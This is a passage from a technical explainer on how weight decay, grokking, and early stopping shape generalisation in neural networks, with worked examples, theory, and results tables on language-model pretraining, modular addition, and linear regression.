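where σ measures the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, and ‖J‖² adds up the squared slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The last term resembles the penalty in label-noise SGD, but here no one has to add noise to the labels. Decay strengthens it indirectly by keeping σ from falling to zero.

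On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, they trained networks with many combinations of η and λ and averaged each network's weights along its training path before measuring it. Runs with the same product ηλ had similar test errors and similar values of ‖J‖. As the product increased, ‖J‖ kept falling, while test error fell and then rose. These results support the proposed mechanism, but they also show that a smaller ‖J‖ does not always mean lower test error. When they reduced noise by lowering the learning rate instead of averaging weights, the relation between the initial learning rate and ‖J‖ reversed, which the conjecture had not predicted.

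### One pass over text

D'Angelo and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 50,000 steps, using AdamW. Even without decay, the gap between training and validation loss was close to zero. Models with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 still reached a lower training loss than the model without decay. An ordinary regulariser would not be expected to lower training loss.

The advantage of weight decay appeared only late in training. Decay keeps the weights smaller and the effective learning rate higher, so training makes faster progress but with more noise. The noise hides this progress until the schedule lowers the learning rate, and the model with decay then overtakes the one without it.

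To test this explanation, they trained a model without decay and raised its learning rate so that η/‖w‖ matched that of a model with decay. The two models' entire loss curves then matched too. An ordinary L2 penalty also gave the improvement, so the decoupling in AdamW was not essential here. The improvement also appeared with SGD with momentum.

Matching the effective learning rate without decay worked only when the weights had 32-bit precision. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the fraction, these runs diverged. In another experiment, with longer passages of text and η = 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while those with decay remained stable. Lowering the learning rate also prevented divergence but slowed training. Decay can therefore have a practical benefit that matching the effective learning rate does not provide.

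Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the matching experiment more precisely. The loss of a 124-million-weight model without decay differed from that of one with λ = 0.1 by 0.0048 on average, compared with 0.011 to 0.016 when only the random seed changed. They also forced models to follow different learning rates and weight norms while keeping the ratio between the two the same. Across 26 comparisons, with models of up to a billion weights and three optimisers, the median difference in loss was 0.0025.

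In another run, Liu and colleagues kept the weight norm small early and let it grow faster near the end than with λ = 0.3. This lowered the final loss further, which is hard to explain if small weights are valuable in themselves. The larger norm helped because it reduced the effective learning rate late in training, when less noise was better.

It is still unclear why the ratio works so well. Transformers contain parts whose output depends on the scale of the weights, so the derivation for normalised layers doesn't strictly apply. Yet when Liu and colleagues made a model less dependent on the scale of its weights by fixing some adjustable scaling factors, the loss curves matched less closely. They also limit their claim to the loss, because two models with matching loss curves can still differ in their internal representations or in how they perform on later tasks.

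### Repeated text

D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. Their evidence for language models comes from training with little or no repeated data. The best weight decay value changes when a model is trained on the same text many times.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the customary λ = 0.1, training for too many epochs raised the validation loss, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weight decay together. The last column gives the time scale implied by their settings at the peak learning rate.

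| Weights | Learning rate | Epochs | Best λ | 1/(ηλ), steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 417 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 208 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 313 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 313 |

The best λ rose from 8 times the usual value for the smallest model to 32 times for the largest. The time scale changed much less, because the larger models used a lower learning rate. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve approached a loss of 3.43 as model size went to infinity.

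When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several independently trained models, each member worked best with less decay and more epochs than a model used alone. Retuning the members lowered the estimated limit for a very large ensemble of 300-million-weight models from 3.34 to 3.27. They suggest that members that overfit more may learn more varied features, which the average can combine.

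Strong decay also helped diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares them with ordinary models, which predict the next token. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models did better on repeated data, but those studies used λ = 0.1 for both kinds of model. With 100 million unique tokens and much stronger decay, the ordinary model reached a loss of 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48.

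Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured when strong decay becomes worthwhile. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion weights, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula adds an overfitting cost to the usual prediction of the loss:

P · R · N/U

where N is the number of weights, U the number of unique tokens, R the number of epochs after the first, and P a fitted constant. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. It also raised the loss in single-epoch training, so strong decay pays off only when the saving is larger than this fixed cost. For a model with 300 million weights and 100 million unique tokens, the saving is 6.3P after four epochs and 31.5P after sixteen.

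They then used a more detailed version of the formula to choose the model size and number of epochs for each setting, and trained models with those choices. The table gives the models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Unique tokens | Compute | Perplexity, λ = 0.1 | Perplexity, λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
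| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

The formula predicted that the two settings would perform equally well at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations for the smaller dataset and 1 × 10¹⁹ for the larger one. Their results were close near those points, and strong decay became the better setting as compute increased. In a wider test with λ from 0.1 to 3.0, the best value rose as compute increased and as data became scarcer.

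Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate the same for every λ, so strong decay may have hurt single-epoch training partly because the learning rate suited weaker decay better. Decay clearly reduces overfitting on repeated text, but neither their experiments nor those of Kim and colleagues show whether it does so by limiting the weights directly or by changing the noise and the effective learning rate.

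### Decay and later fine-tuning

Han and colleagues found that weight decay during pretraining can improve a model's ability to learn new tasks, which they call plasticity. This benefit may not be visible in the pretraining loss. They pretrained models from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, using different values of λ. They then fine-tuned each model on twelve tasks, including six that required step-by-step reasoning, and measured how well it had learned them.

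With 20 tokens per weight, the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss ranged from 0.5 to 1.0, depending on the model. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, 1.0 was the best of the tested values for all four models. In the longer OLMo-2 run, with 140 tokens per weight, validation loss rose with λ, from 2.609 at 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. But after fine-tuning, the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did better than the one trained with 0.1, and 0.3 did best.

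Stronger decay lowered performance before fine-tuning. On five tests of language understanding and common sense, the three models from the longer run scored 61%, 60% and 56%. Models with greater plasticity also sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities. The value of strong decay therefore depends on whether developers plan to use a base model as it is or train it further.

Han and colleagues examined the models' internals to explain why stronger decay made fine-tuning easier. With stronger decay, a linear classifier could more easily read the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal activations, and the query-key products had lower rank. The gap between validation loss and the finished model's loss on its training text was also smaller, even after a single pass. Decay may therefore have some regularising effect in one-pass training too, though D'Angelo and colleagues found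 almost no such gap in their smaller model. These changes occurred together, so the experiments do not show which of them made fine-tuning easier.

Stronger weight decay could also improve plasticity by keeping the effective learning rate higher during pretraining. Yano and colleagues had found that models pretrained without learning-rate decay did better after fine-tuning. When Han and colleagues varied both λ and the learning rate, stronger weight decay still helped. Comparing models with the same effective learning rate throughout pretraining would show whether weight decay improves plasticity in any other way.

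## Grokking: generalisation long after the data are fitted

Weight decay keeps moving the weights after a network has fitted its training data. On some tasks, this slow movement seems to turn a network that has only memorised its examples into one that also gets new examples right. Researchers call such late improvement grokking. Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small networks trained on arithmetic and similar tasks.

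The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With modulus 97, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 questions, and the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on half of the questions, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1.0. Over ten runs, the network took an average of 840 steps to get 99% of the training questions right, and 1,840 to get 99% of the rest right. With weaker weight decay, the delay was much longer.

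### The rule inside the network

According to Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) took apart a trained network and found that it adds numbers by means of a few waves. The idea is to place each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/97 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which a network can do with the identity

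cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Each possible answer c gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. Adding the score for k = 30 lowers that answer's total to 0.63 and raises the correct answer's to 2. A few frequencies can therefore distinguish the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs that never appeared in training.

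Nanda and colleagues also found measures of progress that improve smoothly before test accuracy jumps. The delay-law experiments by Truong and colleagues are consistent with this finding. In five runs, about 12% of the signal lay outside the 21 main frequencies before grokking, and about 0.2% afterwards. The researchers chose those frequencies by looking at the finished networks, so some decrease was to be expected. But the 12% figure suggests that much of the wave structure was already there while the networks still failed on new questions.

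### How decay could cause the delay

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the standard explanation with a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. To add any two numbers, it needs the weights (1, 1). If training starts at (−1, 1), the gradient raises both weights equally, and they soon reach about (0, 2). These weights fit the example, but they predict 2 instead of 4 for the input (3, 1).

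From then on, weight decay causes nearly all the change in the weights. At each step, decay shrinks both weights and the loss gradient restores their sum, which together multiply the difference between them by 1 − ηλ. The weights move along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 until they are close to (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest norm.

With the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.01, the training error falls from 2 to 0.02 in 24 steps, but the difference w₂ − w₁ takes about 4,600 steps to shrink by the same factor. If we round predictions to whole numbers, the prediction for the input (3, 1) becomes correct after about 1,400 steps. A gradual change in the weights can therefore look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

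The model learns addition only because addition happens to be the smallest-norm rule. If the true rule had been "double the second number", the weights (0, 2) would have been correct, and weight decay would have moved the model away from them.

Varma and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why the general solution should have the smaller norm. As Truong and colleagues describe it, a memorising circuit competes with a generalising circuit that produces the same outputs more efficiently. The memorising circuit forms faster, so it fits the data first. Shifting some of the output to the generalising circuit then keeps the loss low and reduces the weight penalty, so weight decay drives the shift until little of the memorising circuit remains.

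Whether weight decay favours the general rule depends on the amount of data. Suppose that memorising requires one unit of squared norm per example, while the general rule requires 300 units however many examples there are. With 4,700 examples, switching to the general rule reduces the squared norm by 4,400 units. With only 200 examples, memorising requires 100 units less than the general rule, so decay favours memorising.

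### What the constrained-optimisation proof covers

Musat proves that, late in training, the weights move along the set of zero-loss solutions, as in the toy model. The proof assumes squared loss, gradient flow, vanishingly small weight decay and a smooth network with at least as many weights as there are outputs to fit.

The argument starts with a network that already fits its training data perfectly. Gradient flow never increases the loss plus the weight decay penalty, so if the penalty is small enough, the weights must stay close to the zero-loss set. Near that set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it, so the loss keeps the weights from leaving the set but barely pushes them along it. Weight decay moves them along the set in the direction that lowers their norm fastest. Musat checked this prediction on small networks learning modular addition, and their actual updates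 matched the predicted direction most closely during grokking.

Most grokking experiments break some of these assumptions. Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite weights, AdamW does not follow gradient flow, and λ = 1.0 is far from zero. The proof also covers only the weight norm, which can fall without changing what the network computes, as in the toy loss ½(uv − 1)².

Kim (2026) makes this distinction precise for linear models in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*. Some slow changes to the weights leave all predictions unchanged, while others preserve the training predictions but change predictions on new inputs. Only the second kind can produce a late fall in test error.

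### The 1/λ delay

If grokking has to wait for decay, the delay should be proportional to decay's time scale, 1/(ηλ). The delay law proposed by Truong and colleagues is

delay ≈ (1/γ) log(V_mem / V_post)

where V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has memorised its data, V_post is the squared norm after grokking, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm contracts. The law takes γ to be roughly proportional to ηλ, so halving λ should double the delay if the two norms stay the same. The researchers tested this with modulus 97 and ten runs for each value of λ:

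| λ | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grok | Squared norm when memorised | Squared norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 | – | – | 232 |

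The 1/λ prediction is roughly right between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0. It covers only the delay after memorisation, and the reported figures imply that this delay fell from about 12,100 steps to 1,000, a twelvefold drop compared with the predicted tenfold. The total time fell only sixfold because it also includes the time needed to memorise the data.

The failures at the two ends have different causes. At λ = 5.0, decay was so strong that the network never memorised its examples. At λ = 0.01, the runs may have been too short for grokking to occur. They ended at 15,000 steps, whereas 1/λ scaling would put grokking at more than 120,000. The squared norm had fallen by 19% by then, and decay alone could have reduced it by only about a quarter.

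Other parts of the law have weaker support. If the norms stayed the same, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should have made grokking take about ten times as long, but it took 57 times as long. The researchers measured γ at about 0.0014 when ηλ was 0.001, and attributed the excess to Adam. But shrinking every weight by 0.1% shrinks the squared norm by 0.2%, so the measured rate is slower than weight decay alone would produce.

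Kim derives the time scale exactly for linear models trained by full-batch gradient descent with momentum and an L2 penalty. If β is the fraction of the previous movement that momentum keeps, the number of steps is approximately proportional to

(1 − β)/(ηλ)

With momentum of β = 0.9, the slow stage takes a tenth as many steps as without momentum. This speed-up disappears if the optimiser applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, as AdamW does. In an experiment on modular addition, the delay closely followed the formula, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes, where exact proportionality would give 1. Kim's theory does not cover adaptive optimisers, minibatch noise or the formation of new features.

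### Does the norm control the timing?

A correlation between norm and timing could arise because the same training process changes both. Truong and colleagues therefore intervened on the norm directly. They used a small two-layer network with modulus 59, which normally grokked when its weight norm had fallen to about 55. That value hardly changed when they varied the share of questions used for training from 30% to 65%, which might suggest a threshold. They then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value, starting after the network had memorised its data:

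| Norm held at | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at every norm, so a norm of 55 is not a threshold. Over most of this range, raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value at grokking roughly doubled the time to grok. The same researchers had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, because they stopped their runs at 20,000 steps.

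In this network, a larger norm delays the transition by more than its effect on the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖, can explain. Lyle and colleagues have argued that this rate drives the transition. But holding the norm at 71.0 instead of 46.4 reduces the rate by only a third, while the time to the transition rises nineteenfold. Raising η by a factor of eight shortened that time by factors of only 1.7 to 3.2.

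The effect depends on the architecture. In a one-layer transformer with normalisation layers, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the timing of grokking by at most a factor of about two. Removing the normalisation made the timing depend strongly on the norm again.

Truong and colleagues also cite evidence of grokking without any fall in the norm. Golechha reports grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm increased. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank solutions, and found that the norm often grew as the network generalised.

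Without weight decay, some other slow process has to keep changing the weights. One candidate is the drift of linear classifiers towards the maximum margin, during which the weight norm and test accuracy can rise together.

A different slow process appears in Gning and Dohmatob (2026), *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, which proves that grokking can occur with λ = 0. In their model, each input contains one weak feature of size ε that always agrees with the label, and d random features that have nothing to do with it. The coefficient of the weak feature is proportional to a product of two weights that starts small. Training quickly uses the random features to classify many of the n training examples correctly, while the product grows on a time scale of

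1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

For ε = 0.01, 400 examples and 360 random features, the wait is 500, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps. Test accuracy stays low until the product has grown. Weight decay makes the wait longer in this model, although it shortens the wait on modular addition. With these numbers, λ = 0.001 prevents the model from learning the weak feature.

The proof requires fewer random features than examples, so the random features alone cannot fit every label. If they could, the error would vanish and nothing would push the model to learn the weak feature. The result therefore shows that, without weight decay, high training accuracy can come long before high test accuracy, but it does not cover grokking after an exact fit.

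For modular arithmetic, there is good evidence that weight decay controls how long generalisation is delayed, at least with AdamW and moderate values of λ. The other cases show that a long delay can have other causes.

### Small norms and short programs

The circuit-efficiency argument assumes that general rules need less norm than memorised answers. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a related result for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and have unlimited working memory. Their weights must be multiples of a fixed number δ, up to some maximum size. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. As K grows, the smallest squared norm of a network that computes the function approaches

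δ² K / log₂ K

so the norm is not equal to the complexity, despite the title. With δ = 1, the formula gives about 100 for a program of 1,000 bits and about 50,000 for one of a million bits.

The proof converts small-norm networks into short programs and vice versa. Every nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm, so a small norm means few nonzero weights. Listing the positions of n such weights takes about n log₂ n bits, which turns the network into a short program. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores it in the pattern of nonzero weights in a large, mostly empty matrix and adds a circuit that reads and runs it. The circuit grows with the program, but it needs far fewer weights than storing the program does.

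Musat also derives a bound on test error for looped networks that fit all their training examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues had found no theorem connecting the low norm of an individual solution to good generalisation, and this bound provides one for a special class of networks. But the bound is loose, since with δ = 1 and a squared norm of 1,000, it stays above 10% with fewer than about 100,000 examples.

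The theorem concerns the best possible network of any size, which training may never find. It also holds only in the limit of very complex functions, whereas modular addition has a very short program. The theorem supports the idea that small norms favour simple rules but does not explain why a particular network groks.

### Stopping rules and larger models

A rule that stops training when the validation loss worsens can end a run before grokking begins. With λ = 0.1, the transformer had memorised its examples after roughly 600 steps but needed about 12,000 more to answer new questions correctly. If the validation loss rises during memorisation, such a rule keeps the memorising network, even if it waits a few hundred steps for an improvement.

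Truong and colleagues propose using the norm to decide how long to wait. They fit a curve to the norm over the first 100 steps after memorisation, use it to estimate the delay, and wait one and a half times that long. Across 60 runs, the estimates were off by 35% on average and nearly always too long. However, all 60 runs used the same task and settings. The norm also can't be used to tell whether there is a general rule to find. On random labels, weight decay could shrink the weights for just as long without any improvement on new data.

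Even on small algorithmic tasks, the delay does not always occur. The same researchers found it in all 20 runs on modular multiplication but in none of the 15 runs on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among a few hidden bits is odd. In the parity runs, the networks learned to answer new questions no later than they fitted the training data, and their norms grew afterwards.

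Modular addition has an exact rule, no wrong labels and a very small dataset, which the runs with λ = 0.1 went through about 1,400 times before they grokked. Language-model pretraining mostly uses each text once, so there is usually no long period in which the model has fitted its data but fails on new text. Fine-tuning for many passes on a small dataset is closer to the modular addition runs, but weight decay may still have too little time to act, because its time scale is 100,000 steps when η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1.

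## Early stopping

On modular addition, the networks gave correct answers to new questions only long after they had fitted their training data. More often, a network that trains for too long gets worse on new data, so engineers try to stop training before that happens. They set aside part of the labelled data as a validation set, which training never uses. At regular intervals they measure the loss on this set and save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. When the loss stops falling, they end training and restore the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

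The validation loss fluctuates, so most rules include a patience, which is the number of consecutive checks without improvement after which training stops. Suppose eight checks give losses of 0.50, 0.42, 0.38, 0.39, 0.36, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.41. With a patience of one, training stops at the fourth check and the engineer keeps the model from the third, which scored 0.38. With a patience of three, training continues to the eighth check and the engineer keeps the model from the fifth, which scored 0.36.

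The lowest of many noisy validation losses usually underestimates the true error slightly, so a fair estimate of the final error needs separate test data. Early stopping also catches only the problems that the validation set measures. A fine-tuned language model can pick up unwanted behaviour while its validation loss is still falling. When the learning rate decays on a schedule, a run stopped halfway through misses the drop in loss that comes with the final low rates.

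### Least squares, one direction at a time

Linear regression shows exactly what stopping does. With n training examples and the loss (1/2n)‖Xw − y‖², each step again multiplies the remaining error in each direction by 1 − ηs, where s is now an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. If c* is the coefficient that fits the data best in a direction, then starting from zero, the coefficient after t steps is

c = [1 − (1 − ηs)^t] c*

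Ridge regression instead trains to the end with an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖². The slope is zero when s(c − c*) + λc = 0, which gives

c = [s/(s + λ)] c*

In a weak direction, where ηts is small, the two fractions are approximately ηts and s/λ. They agree if λ = 1/(ηt), so training for longer corresponds to a weaker penalty. With η = 0.1 and t = 50, the matching λ is 0.2:

| Eigenvalue s | Fraction learned, 50 steps | Fraction learned, ridge |
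|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.833 |
| 0.2 | 0.636 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.048 |

Early stopping and ridge both learn very little along the weakest direction. Most of their benefit comes from this, because c* is noisiest there. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², the noise in c* has variance σ²/(ns), which is a hundred times larger at s = 0.01 than at s = 1. In the strong directions, stopping leaves the coefficients almost unchanged, while ridge removes a sixth of the coefficient at s = 1, even though the data determine it well.

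To see what this costs, let β be the true coefficient in a direction and f the fraction learned. If test inputs vary in the same way as training inputs, the direction adds

s(1 − f)²β² + f²σ²/n

to the test error, on average. The first term comes from signal that the model has not learned and the second from noise that it has. Take 100 examples with σ² = 1, one strong direction with s = 1 and β = 1, and fifty weak ones with s = 0.01 and β = 0.1:

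| Method | Added test error |
|---|---|
| No training | 1.005 |
| Gradient descent, 50 steps | 0.016 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Ridge, best λ (about 0.08) | 0.024 |
| Gradient descent to the end | 0.510 |

Early stopping beats ridge here even at the best λ, because a penalty strong enough to suppress fifty noisy directions also shrinks the useful one.

### Stopping against ridge regression

Ridge can still have lower error on other problems, but Ali and colleagues (2019) showed that, with λ = 1/(ηt), stopped gradient descent has at most 1.69 times the excess error of ridge. With very small steps, stopping always leaves less of the signal unlearned than ridge does, and it learns at most 1.30 times as large a fraction, so its noise term is at most 1.30² = 1.69 times as large. For new inputs, however, their result assumes that the true coefficients favour no direction on average. Without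 that assumption the problem is harder, because the directions in a finite sample do not line up exactly with those of the data source.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, removed the assumption. They prove that for any λ, some stopping time gives an excess error at most a constant factor times ridge's. That stopping time is 1/(ηλ), unless ridge itself fails to generalise, in which case not training at all is enough. Early stopping is therefore "never worse" only up to this constant factor, which can exceed 1.69 and depends on the inputs and the signal-to-noise ratio. The theorem covers Gaussian inputs and some similar distributions, and it requires the true relationship to be linear.

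Ridge, by contrast, can be worse by a factor that grows with the number of examples when the true coefficients are concentrated in the strong directions, as in the example with 51 directions. In one family of problems analysed by Wu and colleagues, the excess error of ridge falls no faster than n^(−4/5), even with the best λ, while that of stopped gradient descent falls as n^(−8/9). Ignoring constants, the difference is a factor of about 3.4 with a million examples. Ridge does worse because it leaves a fraction λ/(s + λ) of a strong coefficient unlearned, whereas the fraction that gradient descent leaves, (1 − ηs)^t, shrinks exponentially with t.

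Neither stopped gradient descent nor one-pass SGD is better on every problem. Wu and colleagues construct a case with one useful direction among at least n² very weak ones. Gradient descent has an excess error of at least order n^(−0.2) there, whatever the stopping time, while one-pass SGD achieves (log n)/n. For 10,000 examples, these errors are about 0.16 and 0.001, again ignoring constants. The gap remains even if the labels contain no noise.

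Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, show a related effect with a single training example. In one version of their model, the input has a useful coordinate of 10 and 1,000 irrelevant ones whose squares add up to 1,000. The label is 1, and the right rule is to divide the useful coordinate by 10. An SGD step from zero that fits the example exactly gives the useful coordinate too little weight, and its test error is 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. A step with ten times the learning rate predicts 10 on the training example, a squared error of 81, but its test error is 0.09. Further steps at that rate on the same example would make the weights diverge. In this model, using the training loss to decide when to stop would mean rejecting the better predictor.

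In the lecture slides *Implicit Regularization*, Wu suggests combining the advantages of one-pass SGD and gradient flow by running SGD for several epochs. This method is the same as one-pass SGD when run for a single epoch, and it reproduces gradient flow when the learning rate is very small, so with good tuning it should do at least as well as either.

### Classifiers that become too confident

Stopping has a larger effect in classification, because the weights of a classifier that separates its training data grow without limit. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied the effect of this growth when an input determines only the probability of each label. In their setup, there are more features than examples, so a linear classifier can still fit every training label.

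Suppose the true probability of an input's label is 0.8. A model that predicts 0.8 has an average logistic loss of 0.50. As the weights grow, the prediction might rise to 0.99 and then to 0.9999, which raises the loss to 0.93 and then to 1.84 without changing the classification. Wu and colleagues prove that the test loss goes to infinity if training never stops, and that the predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount. With a suitable stopping time, both the excess loss and the error in the probabilities approach zero as the number of examples grows.

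Training too long can worsen the direction of the weights as well as make the classifier too confident. For a class of problems in which only a few directions matter, Wu and colleagues prove that every classifier that fits all n of its training labels, including the maximum-margin separator, has an excess error rate of at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Halving this bound takes n⁴ examples instead of n, or a trillion instead of a thousand. Gradient descent that is stopped early needs only a polynomial number of examples to reach a given error.

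In these theorems, the right time to stop is roughly when the training loss falls to that of the true weights. Any lower loss must come partly from fitting the randomness in the labels. Nobody knows the true weights in practice, so the theorems describe a perfectly tuned stopping time that a validation set can only approximate.

The same work compares early stopping with an L2 penalty for any smooth convex loss. If λ = 1/(ηt), the weight vectors the two methods produce point at most 45 degrees apart, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other. These bounds are loose, and they don't cover networks with hidden layers, whose loss is not convex.

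### A bound from stability

Another argument for early stopping is based on how much the trained model depends on any single example. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) consider running SGD on two training sets of n examples that differ in only one example. Both runs process one example at a time and use the same random choices.

At most steps, the two runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and the learning rate is at most 2 divided by the largest curvature, such a step cannot move the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. If no gradient is longer than G, this step adds at most 2ηG to the distance. The loss on any example changes by at most G times the distance, so the expected gap between test loss and training loss is at most

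(2G²/n) Σ η

where the sum runs over the learning rates of all the steps. With G = 1, n = 50,000 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.02 after 5,000 steps and 0.2 after 50,000. Stopping early and lowering the learning rate both keep the sum small.

The argument depends on convexity. Where the loss curves downwards, ordinary steps push the two runs apart. With a curvature of −0.1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by 1.01, and a thousand steps multiply it by about 21,000. For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues prove a weaker bound that requires the learning rate to fall like 1/t, much faster than in most schedules.

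The bound also does not depend on whether the labels are true or random. It must therefore be at least as large as the gap between training and test error that Zhang and colleagues found with random labels, which makes it too loose to explain the good results on true labels. Even a small gap would not guarantee a good model, since an untrained network has no gap on average.

### Wrong labels

Early stopping is especially useful when some training labels are wrong. Suppose 1,000 photographs of cats share one feature, and each also has a unique feature, such as its background. Every label should be +1, but 200 are −1 by mistake. The shared feature has an eigenvalue of about 1, while each unique feature has an eigenvalue of 0.001 because it appears in only one photograph.

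With η = 0.1, a linear model learns 99.5% of the shared pattern in 50 steps, but only 0.5% of what distinguishes one photograph from another. At that point it predicts about 0.6, the average label, for every photograph, so it classifies even the 200 mislabeled ones correctly. Its predictions for those 200 turn negative, matching their wrong labels, only after about 4,700 steps. By then it has learned to associate their backgrounds with the wrong class, so it may also misclassify a new photograph with one of those backgrounds.

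Early stopping can similarly protect networks that learn simple structure first, but only if the errors are scattered. If an annotator mislabels every cat on a sofa, the model can learn the mistake early because those photographs share the sofa as a feature. Early stopping can also prevent the model from learning correct but unusual examples. If only five of the 1,000 photographs show a rare breed, the model learns that breed's own features about 200 times more slowly than a feature all 1,000 share, so training can end before it learns them.

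### When test error falls twice

A stopping rule based on validation loss assumes that once the loss has clearly started to rise, it will not fall to a new low. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found exceptions in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained image classifiers of several sizes for thousands of epochs on CIFAR-10, after replacing some labels with random ones. For large networks, the test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. For networks barely large enough to fit the training data, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. For small networks, it kept falling.

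They explain this by the number of examples that a training procedure could fit almost perfectly. Training for longer raises this number, and they propose that test error is worst when the number is close to the size of the training set. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue instead that different parts of a network learn at different speeds, and that each part has its own best time to stop.

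The least-squares formula shows how this could work. Let a fast group of features have s = 1, and let it add (1 − f)² + 0.5f² to the test error when training has learned a fraction f of it. Let a slow group have s = 0.001 and add 0.5(1 − f)² + 0.05f². With η = 0.1, the total is:

| Steps | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 |
| 20,000 | 0.55 |

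The error rises because the model overfits the fast features, then falls again as the slow ones become useful. Early stopping would need a patience of about 2,000 steps for the error to drop below its first minimum. In this example, it would be best to stop training the fast features after 10 steps and continue training the slow ones. Heckel and Yilmaz do something similar by giving different parts of the network different learning rates, and report that this can remove the double descent and improve the result of early stopping.

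As with grokking, engineers cannot tell from a rising validation loss what would happen much later in training. They can find out by running a few experiments for far longer than usual, but this may cost too much for a large model.

### One pass or many

The reason to stop training a language model depends on whether it sees the same text more than once. In one-pass pretraining, the model predicts each minibatch before learning from it, so the training loss measures performance on unseen text. Memorisation is therefore not a reason to stop, and developers choose the length of training mainly by their budget. A common guideline is 20 tokens per weight, which uses a fixed amount of computation efficiently. Many developers train for far longer to get a better model of the same size. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama-3-8B,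 which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight.

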